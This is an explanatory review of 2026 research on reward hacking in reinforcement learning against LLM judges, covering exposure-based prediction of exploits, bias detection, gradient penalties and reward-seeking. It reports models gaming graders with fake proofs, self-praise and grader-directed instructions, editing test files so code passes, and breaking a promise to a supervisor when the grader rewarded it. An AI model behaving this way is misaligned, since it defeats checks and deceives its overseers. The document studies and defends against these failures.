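An agent can exploit only the flaws in a judge that it encounters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict before training which flaw an agent would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics but that some judges mark as correct, including stray symbols, unsupported claims to be right, and text written to look like instructions to the grader.

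Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore calculate each pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded answers it should earn per training step:

exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts.

In one run, the policy gave 256 answers per step. Before training, 2.13% of its answers appealed to some authority to claim they were right, and the judge accepted 61% of these. The exposure, or expected number of such answers accepted per step, was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. Another 0.59% of answers announced a proof without giving one. The judge accepted 90% of these, but their exposure was only about 1.4. The policy exploited the appeals to authority first, starting at step 60,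 although testing only the judge would have suggested that missing proofs were the bigger problem. The researchers had predicted step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153.

The main experiment had 36 runs, each training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against one of seven judges. The gold check was a program that compared final answers with the correct ones. On its own, the policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them with a short round of fine-tuning before 33 of the runs. Exploitation followed in 12 runs. The researchers later ran six more with only two planted patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions.

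| Predictor | Correct in the 12 exploited main runs | Correct in the six later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Policy's production rate alone | 2 | 4 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited on hard problems in all three runs, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. Newer judges were not necessarily safe either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted one on 85% of problems.

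In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern, but exploitation still began in all four. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would appear first in three of them. The rule delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps in the two runs where it blocked the pattern that had originally come first.

### Why hard problems were the dangerous ones

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The judges were just as easy to fool on easy problems, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns in both groups. What differed was how strongly GRPO reinforced an accepted answer. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

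A = √( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

The factor of 7/8 appears because the software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of √(7 × 0.8 / 1.6), or about 1.9. They accepted about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. One accepted exploit therefore changed the policy more than two and a half times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. The two groups of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. If difficulty is the main explanation, the risk is greatest on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, which are also the tasks where a judge's positive verdicts are least reliable.

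The study is also limited because it tested one small policy on mathematics, and the 12 exploited runs started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, but only 3 to 3.8% in the six later runs. None of the three control runs without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps. Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first, and in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

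Agents can also find such flaws when nobody has planted them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to give empty answers.

### Separating quality from bias

Empty answers are easy to spot, but a judge may also have a mild preference for certain words or a confident tone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

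score = quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while quality stalls or falls. In ordinary training, only the total is visible. The researchers therefore added a bias of their own, so that they could measure it separately. One judge graded each answer by its rubric, and another checked for a single feature, such as self-praise. The reward was

reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

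An answer with a rubric score of 0.4 that praised itself would earn 0.9, more than a plain answer with a score of 0.8.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the added bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to exploit a feature sooner if it was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it only after step 450. On health questions, kindly wishes were about equally common in good and bad answers, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' account, because training that favours good answers also makes their features more common, which raises the exposure of those features.

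Self-praise lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions to 23.7, from 33.3 for the model trained without the added bias. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model (10.5 versus 8.5), so someone relying on that benchmark would have chosen the worse model.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It receives the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bias term. It compares early answers with late ones and proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, then writes code to count that feature and narrow down when the feature began to spread. The best version's estimate of when hacking started was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on the underlying model. Two monitors that examined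 each step separately found no hacking in three of the six runs. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Holding the policy back

Researchers can also change the training itself so that the policy is less likely to reach the judge's mistakes. The usual method is a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward and so keeps the policy close to where it started. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose an alternative that penalises steepness instead of distance:

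maximise J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the average reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient, ∇J, measures how quickly the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. The researchers argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in formatting makes the judge rate a wrong answer highly. True quality should change more gradually, so a policy that avoids steep regions should also avoid many exploits.

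The experiment used school mathematics problems and a weak judge, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that had the correct answer in its prompt. The table shows the share of test problems that the trained policies solved, according to a rule-based gold check.

| Training | 0.5B policy, judge's reward | 1.5B policy, judge's reward | 0.5B policy, rule-based reward | 1.5B policy, rule-based reward |
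|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Both penalties prevented this, and the gradient penalty worked better. But even with the gradient penalty, policies trained on the judge's scores did worse than policies trained on rewards from a simple rule with no penalty.

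The gradient grew as hacking began, so its size may also serve as a warning. But it would not reveal a mistake that the judge makes consistently across many similar answers, because the reward for those answers is high but changes little from one to the next. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such mistakes. Their mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses from a list of tokens.

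The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from one.

### Does the model learn to please its grader?

Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning a single exploit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good work, a model that aims for a high reward behaves just like one that aims to do the task well.

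The researchers separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The measure for a style f is

share of answers in style f when the grader prefers it − share when users prefer it

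A positive result means the model sides with the grader. In other versions, the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented law.

They applied this test to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between users and leadership, with no grader involved.

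Another test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

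Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B that edited test files to make its code pass. On short programming tasks, its average tendency to side with the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a version of Kimi K2.5 trained the same way, the figure rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

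This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what it predicts will earn reward, but the o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was small or uncertain in some kinds of task. The results also concern automated graders in general, including unit tests, so they do not show that training against an LLM judge causes more reward-seeking than training against other graders.

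If a model becomes reward-seeking, a gold check may become less reliable, because a model that recognises the check as another grader can behave well while the check lasts.

### Agents that cannot write to the judge

All these experiments trained language models, which can write persuasive text for the judge to read. A small network that steers a robot or plays a game usually cannot do this, but it can exploit whatever the judge's input leaves out.

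Suppose a judge has to decide from one camera's view whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf. The picture may look the same if the robot is only holding the cup in front of the shelf, in which case even a more capable judge could not tell the difference.

The idea of exposure suggests that the robot could learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose an untrained robot holds the cup in front of the shelf in 20 of 1,000 attempts and the judge accepts half of them. Those attempts earn 10 rewards. If the robot puts the cup down in two other attempts, those earn at most two, so most of the reward would reinforce holding the cup in front of the shelf. Lyu and colleagues tested their formula only on a language model, so its accuracy for robots is unknown.

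Game agents have already exploited other flawed rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, they did so by falling past targets. In NetHack, they did so by hallucinating the Oracle, a case of misalignment by composition.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A more accurate judge would not have prevented this. The designers would need to test the agent in levels where the coin is not on the right.

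In simulated tasks, a program can often read the true position of every object, which provides a gold check that the agent cannot fool with a misleading picture. With a real robot, the check may need a second camera or a person to look at the shelf.

### Matching each safeguard to a failure

The available safeguards address different failures, so one cannot simply replace another.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
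|---|---|---|
| Measuring exposure before training | Known flaws that the starting policy already triggers | New exploits, and patterns that take over later |
| Rule-based checks within the reward | Answers or actions that could never be valid | Exploits that resemble real work |
| KL or gradient penalty | Large or abrupt moves towards the judge's mistakes | Mistakes close to the starting policy, for a KL penalty, or spread over many similar answers, for a gradient penalty |
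| Gold checks during training | A rising score without real improvement | Mistakes that the gold check shares with the judge |
| Stopping early | Damage after the gold score has peaked | Bad habits learned before the peak |

A rule works best when it excludes a whole class of invalid answers, since blocking one pattern leaves the others available. Lyu and colleagues wrote a set of rules that detected all 14 patterns in their study and wrongly flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. If such rules were part of the reward, they would rarely penalise genuine solutions to similar problems.

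A program or a person is a safer gold check than another language model, because an exploit that works on one model may work on others. People should also read some of the highest-scoring answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered that their best results came from deception.

To stop at the right time, researchers need a signal other than the judge's score, which may still be rising when the gold score has begun to fall. Frequent gold checks provide one, but they can be expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper signal that uses only the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the policy was to give the same answers without the rubric. For each answer, the measure is

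average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The measure is usually negative, and it approaches 0 as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o mini as judge, it stopped improving partway through training, while the judge's score continued to rise. But because the measure depends on the same rubric as the reward, it cannot show that the rubric leaves out something important, such as a penalty for false claims.
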